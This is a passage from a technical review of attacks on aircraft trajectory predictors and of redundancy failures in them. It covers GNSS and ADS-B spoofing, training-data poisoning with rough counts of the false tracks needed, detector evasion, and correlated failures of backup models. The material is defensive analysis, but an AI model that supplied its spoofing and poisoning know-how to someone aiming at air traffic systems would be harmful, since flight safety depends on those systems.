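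The better road studies also show how to test an aircraft predictor. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) argues that altered tracks must follow realistic traffic behaviour, because a test reveals little if simple checks could detect the changes. For aircraft, this implies limiting turn rate, climb rate and acceleration, and keeping reported speed consistent with successive positions. It also implies stating the changes in metres, feet and knots, and comparing them with normal ADS-B errors.

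A flight plan or published route might help an aircraft predictor as a map helps a road predictor, by making some false manoeuvres less plausible. This is a reasonable guess, but the analogy is limited because controllers often take aircraft off their planned routes. A predictor that gave too much weight to the plan would miss those changes.

### Other tests on aircraft predictors

Few studies since 2020 have tested attacks on aircraft predictors, and one of them involved the same laboratory. In *The attack and defense on aircraft trajectory prediction algorithms* (2022), van Iersel, Murrieta-Mendoza and colleagues, including Hashemi and Botez, tested three models that predict an aircraft's future heading: random forest and extreme gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, and a deep neural network. Gradient boosting resisted the altered inputs best. The researchers conclude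 that adversarial training may help against weaker attacks, a far more cautious claim than the one in Hashemi's thesis abstract of the same year.

In the most relevant recent work, *Dynamic Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum Iterative Attack With Small Perturbation for 4D-Flight Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked four current models that forecast position and time from ADS-B data. They report that minimal changes to the input effectively disrupted the predictions of all four. They also tried to make the changes hard to notice by keeping them smooth and altering few points, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of the 2020 experiments. Their results are independent evidence that the vulnerability is not confined to the models Hashemi and colleagues built. How serious it is for air traffic depends on the size of the input changes and how far the forecasts moved in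 response.

No comparable test on an aircraft predictor seems to have appeared in 2026 so far. The recent measurements, including those of Li and colleagues, are about road vehicles.

Some aviation studies use "robust" to mean resistant to random noise, which is different from resistance to deliberate changes. *Noise robust aircraft trajectory prediction via autoregressive transformers with hybrid positional encoding* (2025) presents a model designed for noisy data. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* includes tests of a traffic-flow model with random noise in the aircraft data and with some aircraft missing. Such tests are useful for accidental faults but give little assurance about deliberate ones. By the square-root rule above, a roughly linear model with 258 inputs could tolerate random noise of a given size and still fail under a deliberate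 change one-sixteenth as large.

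## How false data could reach a predictor and affect traffic

An attacker can feed false data to a trajectory predictor without access to it. The predictor depends on radio signals that an outsider can disturb, on recorded flights that engineers collect from many sources, and on software and data from suppliers. Interference with satellite navigation already disrupts flights every day, but the attacks on learned predictors in the previous section were all research experiments.

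### Satellite navigation signals

Signals from GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, leaving the receiver with a less accurate position or none at all. In spoofing, the receiver picks up imitation signals and calculates a false position from them. The aircraft's own transmitter then broadcasts the false position in a genuine ADS-B message. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the trade body for air traffic service providers, notes that ADS-B cannot switch to the aircraft's other navigation systems.

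Interference requires a transmitter within radio range of the aircraft, but no access to the aircraft, the air traffic network or the predictor. CANSO attributes nearly all spoofing to states that are in a conflict or preparing for one, and says these states are not targeting airliners.

Several checks can expose a false position. Crews can compare it with ground-based radio beacons and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations. Controllers can compare it with radar. ADS-B reports contain ratings of the position's integrity and accuracy, which may drop during interference. But a spoofed receiver may give its false position a good rating, because the imitation signals appear valid. According to CANSO, current aircraft and air traffic systems do not detect spoofing automatically. The reported altitude usually stays correct, because it comes from air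 pressure.

### ADS-B broadcasts

ADS-B messages are unencrypted and contain no proof of who sent them. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker on the ground can record genuine messages and replay them later, or invent messages from a nonexistent aircraft, known as a ghost. An aircraft can also transmit under another aircraft's identity.

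These attacks require a transmitter within range of the receiver and knowledge of the message format, which is public. A ghost aircraft produces no radar echo and normally matches no flight plan, so an air traffic system with radar can detect it in two ways. An aircraft with a false identity is harder to detect, because radar confirms that an aircraft is there.

Public feeds, such as the one that supplied FlowATC's data, combine reports from many receivers. A predictor that uses such a feed also relies on the receivers' owners to pass on what they received.

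### Training data

Data poisoning means adding false records to a model's training data. An attacker needs access to the archive or a way to get false reports recorded while engineers are collecting data, which false broadcasts could provide.

The number of false records an attacker needs depends on how common the flight pattern is. A model trained on squared error returns an average of past outcomes. If a share p of the records with a similar past track is false, and these records put the aircraft a distance D from the genuine average, the forecast moves by

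p · D

To move the forecast for a flight pattern by 1 mile with records that are 8 miles off, an attacker has to supply 12.5 per cent of the pattern's records. On a route with 10,000 genuine flights, that takes about 1,430 false tracks. For a pattern with only 20 genuine flights, three are enough. These figures are rough because a neural network also learns from flights on other patterns, but they suggest that rare manoeuvres are the easiest to poison.

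GNSS spoofing can have the same effect even when nobody is targeting the model. Cleaning steps like FlowATC's would not remove plausible false positions, so a team that collected tracks near a conflict zone could train its model on them. Testing on other flights from the same period might not reveal the problem, because the test set would contain the same kind of false positions. Comparing the tracks with radar records could reveal it, and Ying and colleagues suggest using radar to confirm the messages in a training database.

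### Software and data suppliers

A predictor also depends on software libraries, model files, aircraft performance data, weather forecasts and flight plans, many of which come from other organisations. To change them, an attacker needs access to a supplier's systems or the delivery channel, or an insider's help. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (Habler and Shabtai, 2017) gives air traffic staff and maintenance workers as examples of insiders who could manipulate ADS-B data during processing. Checks on the radio signal do not detect this manipulation, because it happens after the signal is received.

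The usual protections are restricted access, digital signatures on files, and acceptance tests with recorded traffic. A signature shows that a file has not changed since the supplier signed it, but the file may already have been wrong. Acceptance tests should catch a change that makes forecasts worse in general, but they can miss one that affects only a few rare inputs. An attacker who obtained the model file would have the parameters needed for the gradient method in the previous section.

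### Recorded interference

The best recent figures cover interference with satellite navigation (GNSS). IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade body, counts losses of GPS signal that aircraft recorded automatically and, separately, incidents that people reported. The European figures come from *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Resilience*, a paper that European states presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, in July 2025.

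| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights, recorded on board (IATA) | 28.1 in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| Jamming incidents reported to IATA | Up 67% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Spoofing incidents reported to IATA | Up 193% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Interference events reported in Europe (ICAO) | 3,200 in 2022, 12,000 in 2024 |

Recorded signal losses almost levelled off in 2025, at about twice the rate of 2021. However, this measure can miss spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for the same programme. Reported spoofing rose much faster, but reports depend on people recognising and reporting the problem, so some of the rise may be due to greater awareness.

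Different incident counts are not comparable. CANSO cites an estimate of more than 3,000 incidents a day worldwide in August 2024. At that rate, there would be as many incidents in four days as European states counted in the whole year.

The problem has also spread beyond the edges of conflict zones in Europe and the Middle East. ICAO's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026), a paper by two airline associations, describes a significant rise in signal losses since September 2025 over Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency warns in its bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026) that interference has become more intense and more sophisticated, but the agency does not consider it an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action.

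### Effects on surveillance and flight

The EASA bulletin lists corrupted ADS-B among the effects of interference, and IATA's risk assessment lists false ADS-B positions as a possible contributor to mid-air collisions. Interference can also affect other surveillance, because some ground systems use GNSS for timing. CANSO explains that a radar whose GNSS clock fails can lose its tracks, and that the air traffic system may then extrapolate them from the last known positions. A predictor that receives these tracks bases its forecast on estimated positions.

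The effects of GNSS interference can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 480 knots flies 240 nautical miles in 30 minutes, so its reports may be false or missing in airspace without interference.

CANSO's most detailed figures come from an unnamed region next to a conflict zone, where controllers filed 2,653 reports of interference in 2024. They classified 799 as spoofing. In 513 cases, the controller had to give the crew headings because the aircraft could not navigate by itself. Fifty aircraft deviated from their clearances, 41 laterally and nine by climbing without coordination with the controller. One of the climbs caused a loss of separation with another aircraft at about 38,000 feet. There were also 24 reports of problems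 with TCAS and one of an effect on radar.

GNSS interference can make a forecast wrong even if the surveillance data are perfect, because it changes what the aircraft does. In April 2024, an aircraft cleared to land was at 1,800 feet when its crew received a ground proximity warning, which CANSO attributes to GNSS interference. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published altitude for an abandoned approach was 2,000 feet. Almost any predictor would have forecast a landing. No other aircraft was above it, and it later landed safely.

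None of the incidents these organisations describe is an attack on a learned predictor. This is weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because the organisations were collecting reports of navigation interference, and an attack on a predictor might look like an ordinary bad forecast. The studies covered here document attacks only on recorded and simulated data.

### From a false forecast to a traffic decision

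In flow planning, a false forecast mostly causes delays. Suppose a sector (a block of airspace that one team of controllers handles) can take 40 aircraft an hour. If the forecast is 46 but only 38 will enter, planners may delay six flights unnecessarily. If the forecast is 38 but 46 will enter, planners delay none, and the controllers get six more aircraft than they can comfortably handle. The controllers can still slow aircraft down or refuse to accept more from the neighbouring sector.

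A few false positions would probably have little effect on such a count, particularly one predicted hours ahead, which relies mostly on flight plans. Regional interference is more serious because, like an error in the wind forecast, it can shift many predictions in the same direction.

A single false position can make a conflict detection tool miss a conflict or give a false alert. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are going to pass 2 nautical miles apart, and the separation minimum is 5. If one aircraft's reported track is 4 miles too far from the other's, the forecast distance is 6 miles and the tool gives no warning. If the reported track is 4 miles too close, a safe distance of 8 miles is forecast as 4 and the tool gives a false alert. The controller may then turn an aircraft that was in no danger, which adds work and could bring it closer to a third aircraft. Controllers also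 learn to distrust a tool that often gives false alerts.

A missed conflict does not lead directly to a collision. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and know which clearances they have given. The ground safety net and TCAS would still act, but only in the last two minutes or so. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 miles per minute, so they are 160 miles apart ten minutes before they meet and only 32 miles apart two minutes before. By then the aircraft need an urgent instruction, when a small change of course would have been enough earlier.

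Which of these protections still works depends on where the false information entered.

| False information | Controller's display | Ground safety net | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed position, no radar coverage | Shows the false position | Calculates from the false position | Usually works, because it measures range itself |
| Spoofed position, with radar coverage | May show the true position or a disagreement | Depends on how the system combines its sources | Usually works |
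| Ghost aircraft | May show an extra aircraft | May give a false alert | Normally gets no reply from a ghost |
| Poisoned or altered predictor | Shows true positions and a false forecast | Works, if its software is separate | Works |

An attack on the predictor alone therefore leaves more protections intact than false surveillance data does. The table includes the word "usually" because a false position can set off a terrain warning in the cockpit, and terrain warnings take priority over TCAS. CANSO warns that a false terrain warning can suppress a genuine collision warning. The same interference can make an aircraft climb unexpectedly and leave its crew without a TCAS warning about nearby aircraft.

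### Comparison with radar and multilateration

Radar is the most direct check on an ADS-B position because it measures the aircraft's position from the ground. Suppose the difference between the two positions normally has a standard deviation of 150 metres, and the system raises an alarm at three times that, 450 metres. A false position 5 miles away triggers the alarm at once. One that drifts away from the true position at 5 metres per second triggers it after about 90 seconds, whereas a filter using only ADS-B would follow the drift indefinitely. But radar does not reach across oceans, and it misses aircraft behind mountains.

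Multilateration locates a transmitter from the times at which its signal reaches several ground stations. For an aircraft at position p and stations at s₁ and s₂,

|p − s₁| − |p − s₂| = c · (t₁ − t₂)

The vertical bars stand for distance, t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times, and c is the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond. One pair of stations narrows the position to a curved surface. Four stations give three independent differences in arrival time, which are usually enough to fix a position in three dimensions.

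Two stations are enough to test a claimed position. If an aircraft reports that it is 60 kilometres from one station and 30 from the other, its signal should reach the nearer station 100 microseconds earlier. A measured difference of 40 microseconds shows that the message came from somewhere else. The test detects both a ghost broadcast from the ground and a spoofed aircraft, which still transmits from its true position.

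Multilateration needs precise clocks, because an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres. CANSO notes that most multilateration systems synchronise their stations by GNSS. Interference that reaches the stations can therefore disable the check just when controllers need it. *VizADS-B* (Akerman, Habler and Shabtai, 2019) also mentions earlier research in which a sophisticated attacker misled multilateration by transmitting from several places.

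EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) describes an additional check now in development. Future ADS-B messages would report whether the aircraft's GNSS receiver has detected interference, so that ground systems could give less weight to the affected positions. This would help only if the receiver detected the interference, which is difficult with spoofing today.

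### Message authentication

With message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message and attaches it. A receiver can then check that the key's owner sent the message and that nobody has changed it. This would stop outsiders from faking aircraft, and from replaying old messages if the code also covered the time of transmission.

Authentication is hard to add to ADS-B. An extended message has 112 bits, of which 56 hold the surveillance data. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits, which would need the data fields of ten messages. Ying and colleagues consider one proposal for signing messages hardly scalable because of the extra messages. Aviation authorities would also have to distribute keys to aircraft worldwide, withdraw stolen keys, and replace or modify equipment already in service.

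Even perfect authentication of an aircraft's messages would not guarantee that its reported position is true, because an aircraft with a spoofed receiver would put a valid signature on a false position. Preventing this requires authenticating the satellite signals as well. In their paper to ICAO, the European states ask manufacturers to support services that do this, including one from Europe's Galileo system, but warn that airlines will need time to upgrade their equipment.

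### Learned detectors of false ADS-B data

The difficulty of changing ADS-B led researchers to look for false messages in the existing data. Habler and Shabtai's detector of 2017 was, to their knowledge, the first use of machine learning to secure ADS-B. They trained a separate model for each of six routes, using between 54 and 80 flights per route. The model takes 15 consecutive messages, compresses them and tries to reconstruct them. Because it has learned only from normal flights, it should reconstruct false messages badly. The anomaly score adds up the differences between each message x and its reconstruction x̂:

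score = Σ (1 − cos(x, x̂))

Here cos is 1 if the two lists of values point in the same direction. The alarm threshold was set so that 95 per cent of normal windows scored below it.

The researchers replaced 70 messages in each test flight with false ones. The detector found every attack. Its false alarm rate averaged 4.3 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the threshold allows by design. It reacted at the first message when the researchers added strong random noise or inserted part of a different route. When they made the altitude drift, it flagged only 37 to 65 per cent of the affected windows, and the first alarm came after 26 to 37 messages on average.

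The drift added 400 feet with every message, so the altitude error exceeded a vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet by the third message and was more than 10,000 feet when the alarm came. A detector can therefore have a detection rate of 100 per cent and still be much too slow for conflict detection. Raising an alarm only after 15 flagged windows in a row reduced false alarms to between 0.05 and 1.28 per cent and still caught every attack, but it delays the alarm further.

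Habler and Shabtai's method examines each aircraft separately and needs a new model for each route. Akerman and colleagues addressed these limitations in 2019 with VizADS-B, which turns all traffic within an area of 10,000 square kilometres into a series of images and looks for unusual changes from one image to the next. It also marks the suspicious part of the image so that a pilot can judge the alarm. They tested it on a week of traffic around each of five airports, with five types of attack, and it detected most of them.

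The same year, Ying and colleagues took a different approach with SODA, a detector that examines the radio waveform rather than the plausibility of the track. One neural network classifies each message as genuine or sent by a ground-based attacker. A second estimates which aircraft sent the message from small peculiarities of the signal, and SODA compares this estimate with the identity in the message. The first network caught 99.34 per cent of false messages and wrongly flagged 0.43 per cent of genuine ones. With 238 aircraft to choose from, the second identified the right one 96.66 per cent of the time.

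These rates are less impressive in a live feed. Ying and colleagues put the average at one message per aircraft every half second, so 100 aircraft send 200 messages a second. At 0.43 per cent, SODA would wrongly flag about 50 of them every minute. A system could wait for several flags on the same aircraft before acting, but it may repeatedly flag an aircraft in error if that aircraft has an unusual transmitter.

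The team recorded genuine messages in the open but produced the false ones in a shielded chamber or over a cable, so the network may have learned to distinguish the recording conditions as well as the transmitters. After training only on ghost aircraft, it detected just 0.30 per cent of attacks that replayed a recorded waveform. Ying and colleagues conclude that their detector does not generally recognise attacks missing from its training data.

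SODA would also accept the false positions now common near conflict zones, because the aircraft's own transmitter sends them and the waveform is genuine. A detector that examines the track might detect them, but it may also flag a real diversion around a storm.

In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025) checked for false data at an earlier point, looking for spoofed satellite signals instead of false ADS-B messages. They simulated attacks at random places around the world and compared LSTMs with models based on the transformer, the design behind current language models. The best model had an error rate of 0.16 per cent, but both the training and test data came from a simulator, so real spoofing could be harder to detect. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) returns to ADS-B messages and builds on earlier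 studies of anomaly detection and pre-training, in which a model first learns general patterns from a large amount of data.

A simpler way to detect spoofing would be to compare each aircraft's position with the predictor's forecast. CANSO recommends that air traffic systems make this comparison with the planned track and alert the controller to possible spoofing. A sudden difference from the forecast, however, might equally mean that the aircraft had turned and the forecast was wrong.

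A learned detector can itself be fooled. To mislead both a predictor f and a detector with score A and alarm threshold τ, an attacker looks for an altered input x′ that makes

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ as large as possible, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and A(x′) < τ

The last condition rules out some attacks, so adding a detector cannot make the attacker's task easier. How much harder it makes the task depends on what the detector measures. A detector trained on the same tracks as the predictor may well treat the same inputs as normal. Radar gives better protection because the attacker would have to falsify a separate physical measurement.

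### Predictor or input?

The recorded incidents support the view that the main weakness is unauthenticated input, which affects every predictor, whereas Hashemi and colleagues treat security as a problem of learned predictors. A position that is 5 miles wrong also causes errors in a physics-based predictor, the controller's display and the ground safety net. A cross-check with radar protects all three, but making the predictor more robust would not protect the display or the safety net.

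Still, learned predictors may respond more strongly to changes that pass the cross-check. In the radar example, an attacker can move the latest position by up to 450 metres without setting off the alarm. A straight-line forecast two minutes ahead, with speed measured over one minute, would then be wrong by 1,350 metres, or about 0.7 nautical miles. A learned predictor would add a weakness if the same change moved its forecast by 5 miles, but it would be safer than the straight-line forecast if the change moved it by only 500 metres. The 2020 experiments did not include this comparison, so they cannot show which predictor is safer.

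A clearer difference is that false tracks in the training data can poison a machine-learned predictor, but not the equations of motion in a physics-based one. Someone could alter the physics-based predictor's performance data or wind forecast, but an engineer can check those values individually, unlike the parameters of a neural network.

Air traffic organisations should probably secure and cross-check the input data first, since the interference recorded so far enters there. This would also block many attacks on learned predictors, because those attacks depend on changing the live data. It would not help if a model had already learned from false tracks, so engineers also need to compare the training records with radar before using them.

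## Why backup predictors can fail together

Checks on the input data will not prevent every bad forecast, so an air traffic organisation might also install a second predictor as a backup. This helps only if the backup forecasts well when the first predictor fails. Predictors trained on the same records often fail on the same flights, so the backup adds much less protection than its failure rate suggests.

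### Duplicate units and voting

In the simplest kind of redundancy, a second unit takes over when the first stops. A unit that keeps running but gives wrong output is harder to handle. Comparing two units can show that they disagree, but not which is wrong. With three units, a voter can choose the majority output.

Forecasts are continuous values, so two working predictors rarely output exactly the same position. A voter with three predictors can therefore take the median of their outputs. If two predictors put an aircraft 40 and 41 miles along its route and a faulty third puts it at 90, the median is 41. A single faulty predictor cannot move the median outside the range of the other two.

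If each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong when at least two fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p at one in 1,000, this is about three in a million. For a primary predictor A and a backup B, the probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability that B fails on an input where A has failed. If the failures are independent, it equals B's ordinary failure rate. Two predictors that each fail on one input in 1,000 then fail together on one in a million. But if B fails in 80 per cent of the cases where A does, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.8, or 8 in 10,000. For a centre that makes a million forecasts a day, that means 800 joint failures a day instead of one. Testing each predictor separately cannot reveal the difference, because B fails on one input in 1,000 either way.

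Engineers call the failure of several redundant components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Even an occasional one can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that 10 per cent of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects all units, and that the rest are independent. A pair then fails together with a probability of about

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

The shared cause accounts for over 99 per cent of this, and a third unit would not reduce it.

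### Hardware faults in model weights

Duplicate units work best against random hardware faults. In a learned predictor, such a fault can change a weight, which is a parameter set during training. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A cosmic ray or a failing memory cell can flip one of these bits, and the effect depends heavily on which bit flips.

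| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is zero in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a typical network. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ or produces a value that is not a finite number. The other flips shrink, double or slightly alter a single weight, or reverse its sign, and a network with millions of weights can usually tolerate that. Each 32-bit weight has one top exponent bit, so about 3 per cent of random flips are of the most dangerous kind.

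Engineers study these effects by fault injection, flipping bits on purpose and comparing the outputs. In neural networks, they generally find that most single flips barely change the output and that flips in the high exponent bits cause most of the serious errors. Much of this work uses image classifiers, where a small error often leaves the label unchanged. A trajectory predictor outputs positions, so any error moves the forecast. In their 2023 tests with a simulated drone, Hashemi and colleagues disabled inputs rather than weights, so those tests do not measure tolerance of memory faults.

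Error-correcting memory removes most of this risk. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Correcting a flipped bit restores the exact weight, so the forecast does not change. But this protects only stored data, so a fault in the processor can still corrupt the calculation.

Range limits can contain some of those faults. Engineers record the highest and lowest values that each part of the network produces on normal data, and the software resets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If a neuron's output stayed between 0 and 6 during training and a corrupted weight drives it to 10³⁷, the software reduces it to 6. The forecast may still be wrong, but the error is far smaller. Range limits don't correct a weight that changes from 0.5 to −0.5 if the neuron's output stays within its normal range.

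Two copies of a predictor on separate computers are very unlikely to suffer the same harmful bit flip at the same time. But they will make the same error if someone installs the same corrupted model file on both.

### Independently written programs

Identical copies also share every mistake in their software. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter compares their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

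Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

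Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

The results for individual pairs show that a backup's own failure rate can be misleading. Version 8 failed on 323 tests. Version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them too, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 22 was the least reliable program of all and failed ten times as often as version 20 overall, but it failed on only 36 of those 323 tests, so it would have been a much better backup.

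Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not an unclear specification. One possible explanation they suggest for shared mistakes in general is that some parts of any problem are harder than others. They also caution that they tested one small problem and that their result does not make N-version programming useless, though the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

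Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI tools. Models from several companies produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, while about 115 would be expected if versions failed independently. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

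Voting still reduced failures by two-thirds. Single versions failed on an average of 387 tests, and groups of three with a majority vote failed on an average of 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.3, a reduction of more than 99.9 per cent.

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Ron and colleagues credit Eckhardt and Lee with the theory. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. For two such versions, the joint failure rate is

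E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the variation in difficulty. Suppose no version fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the rest. Each version's overall failure rate is one in 1,000, but two versions both fail at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate under independence, even though the versions fail independently on any given input. Trajectory prediction probably has this pattern, since most flights are routine and a few are hard for every predictor.

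Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

Systems that don't use machine learning can also have shared faults. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the primary and backup flight-plan processing computers for UK air traffic control within about 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how it happened.

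The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan complied with the international rules. Eurocontrol's central system had added waypoints to the route before forwarding it. The UK software had to find the part of the route inside UK airspace. It identified the entry point, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so they were not in that plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match, which placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

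This was impossible, so the primary system disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan in the same way and disconnected too. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so P(B | A) was 1 for this input.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with a typical 800 for the automatic system. Each time engineers reconnected the automatic system, the message queue delivered the same plan, which stopped the system again. Automatic processing resumed after nearly six hours. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, but the review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by it.

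The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this problem. NATS, which runs UK en-route air traffic control, and its supplier told the review panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults. NATS uses different software in the backups for some of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said that developing and checking separate software for other systems was expensive. The panel concluded that the system should have had a better way, such as quarantine, to isolate a flight plan that would stop it.

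An addendum from July 2024 suggests that even modest diversity might have been enough. The original 2018 software had a check that would have sent this flight plan for manual processing and let the system continue, but the supplier left the check out of its 2021 rewrite. A backup running the older version would probably not have failed on this plan, although it might not have handled the new airspace structure that prompted the rewrite.

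The UK failure was easy to notice because the computers stopped. Two learned predictors with a shared fault would normally keep producing forecasts, and users could mistake their agreement for evidence that the forecasts are correct.

### Shared causes in learned predictors

Learned predictors can share their training flights, the recorded outcomes used as labels, their live data and the hidden causes missing from that data. Hidden causes alone can make their errors similar. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines a model's error as the true value minus the prediction, and measures how strongly the errors of two models correlate. As explained earlier, part of the error comes from hidden causes and the rest from the model itself. The part from hidden causes is identical for every model with the same inputs. If the hidden causes have a standard deviation of h and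 each model adds unrelated errors with a standard deviation of m, the correlation between the two models' errors is

ρ = h² / (h² + m²)

If h is 1 mile and m is 0.5 miles, ρ is 0.8. If engineers improve both models until m is 0.25 miles, ρ rises to 0.94. Improving the models can therefore make them less effective backups for each other, in the sense that their remaining errors overlap more.

Averaging several models helps little when their errors are strongly correlated. If the models have equal error variance and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, the average of N models has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of a single model. With ρ at 0.8, averaging three models reduces the typical error by only 7 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if their errors were uncorrelated.

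The closest large-scale evidence comes from weather forecasting. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models with very different architectures. All had been trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and all started their forecasts from the same data. About half of the error variance was common to the models after one day, and about 60 per cent after five, so the different architectures did not make the errors independent. Shared training is not the only cause, because the models also had the same starting data and some weather is unpredictable for any of them.

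Models trained on the same labels can share a mistake that tests against those labels don't reveal. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) traces an unphysical temperature error to ERA5 itself rather than to GraphCast, a model trained on it. If several models learn such an error, they will agree with one another and appear correct when tested against ERA5. False positions in an archive of flight tracks could have the same effect on trajectory predictors.

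Researchers have measured error correlation most often in language models, which are a more distant comparison for trajectory predictors. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The formula for ρ also implies that correlation rises with accuracy.

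Voting among such models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

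Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give limits on the accuracy of any rule for choosing among several models' outputs. A rule can be right only when at least one model is right, and a sensible rule is right whenever all of them are. For the two predictors with an 80 per cent overlap, a sensible rule would therefore be right between 99.88 and 99.92 per cent of the time. A single predictor already achieves 99.9 per cent, so even a perfect rule would add only 0.02 percentage points.

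No comparable figures seem to exist for aircraft predictors on ordinary flights. The closest evidence comes from deliberate attacks, in which inputs altered to mislead one of Hashemi's six models usually misled the others too.

### What a different backup can change

Each kind of difference between two predictors removes some shared causes and leaves others.

| Cause of failure | Backup that could still forecast well |
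|---|---|
| Memory or processor fault | Any predictor on separate hardware, including an identical copy |
| Mistake in the model's code or design | A separately developed model |
| Flights missing from the training records | A model trained on records that include them, or a physics-based predictor |
| False tracks in the training records | A model trained on tracks checked against radar, or a physics-based predictor |
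| Wrong wind forecast | A predictor that uses a different forecast |
| False live position | A predictor that uses an independent source, such as radar |
| Unknown instruction from a controller | Only a predictor that receives the instruction |

Using a different architecture addresses only part of this list, but it can still help. In tests on road traffic, *Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) found that groups combining different models lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than single models. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) improved forecasts of rare cases by taking a weighted average of three models. The gains came mostly where the models predicted roughly the same maneuver, such as turning or going straight, but different exact paths, since averaging a left turn with a right turn would produce a path that no vehicle takes.

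Models that disagree during training may still fail together later. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) reports that methods encouraging different predictions only on the training data often perform poorly after a mild change in the data. Engineers therefore need to measure joint failures on unfamiliar flights as well as ordinary ones.

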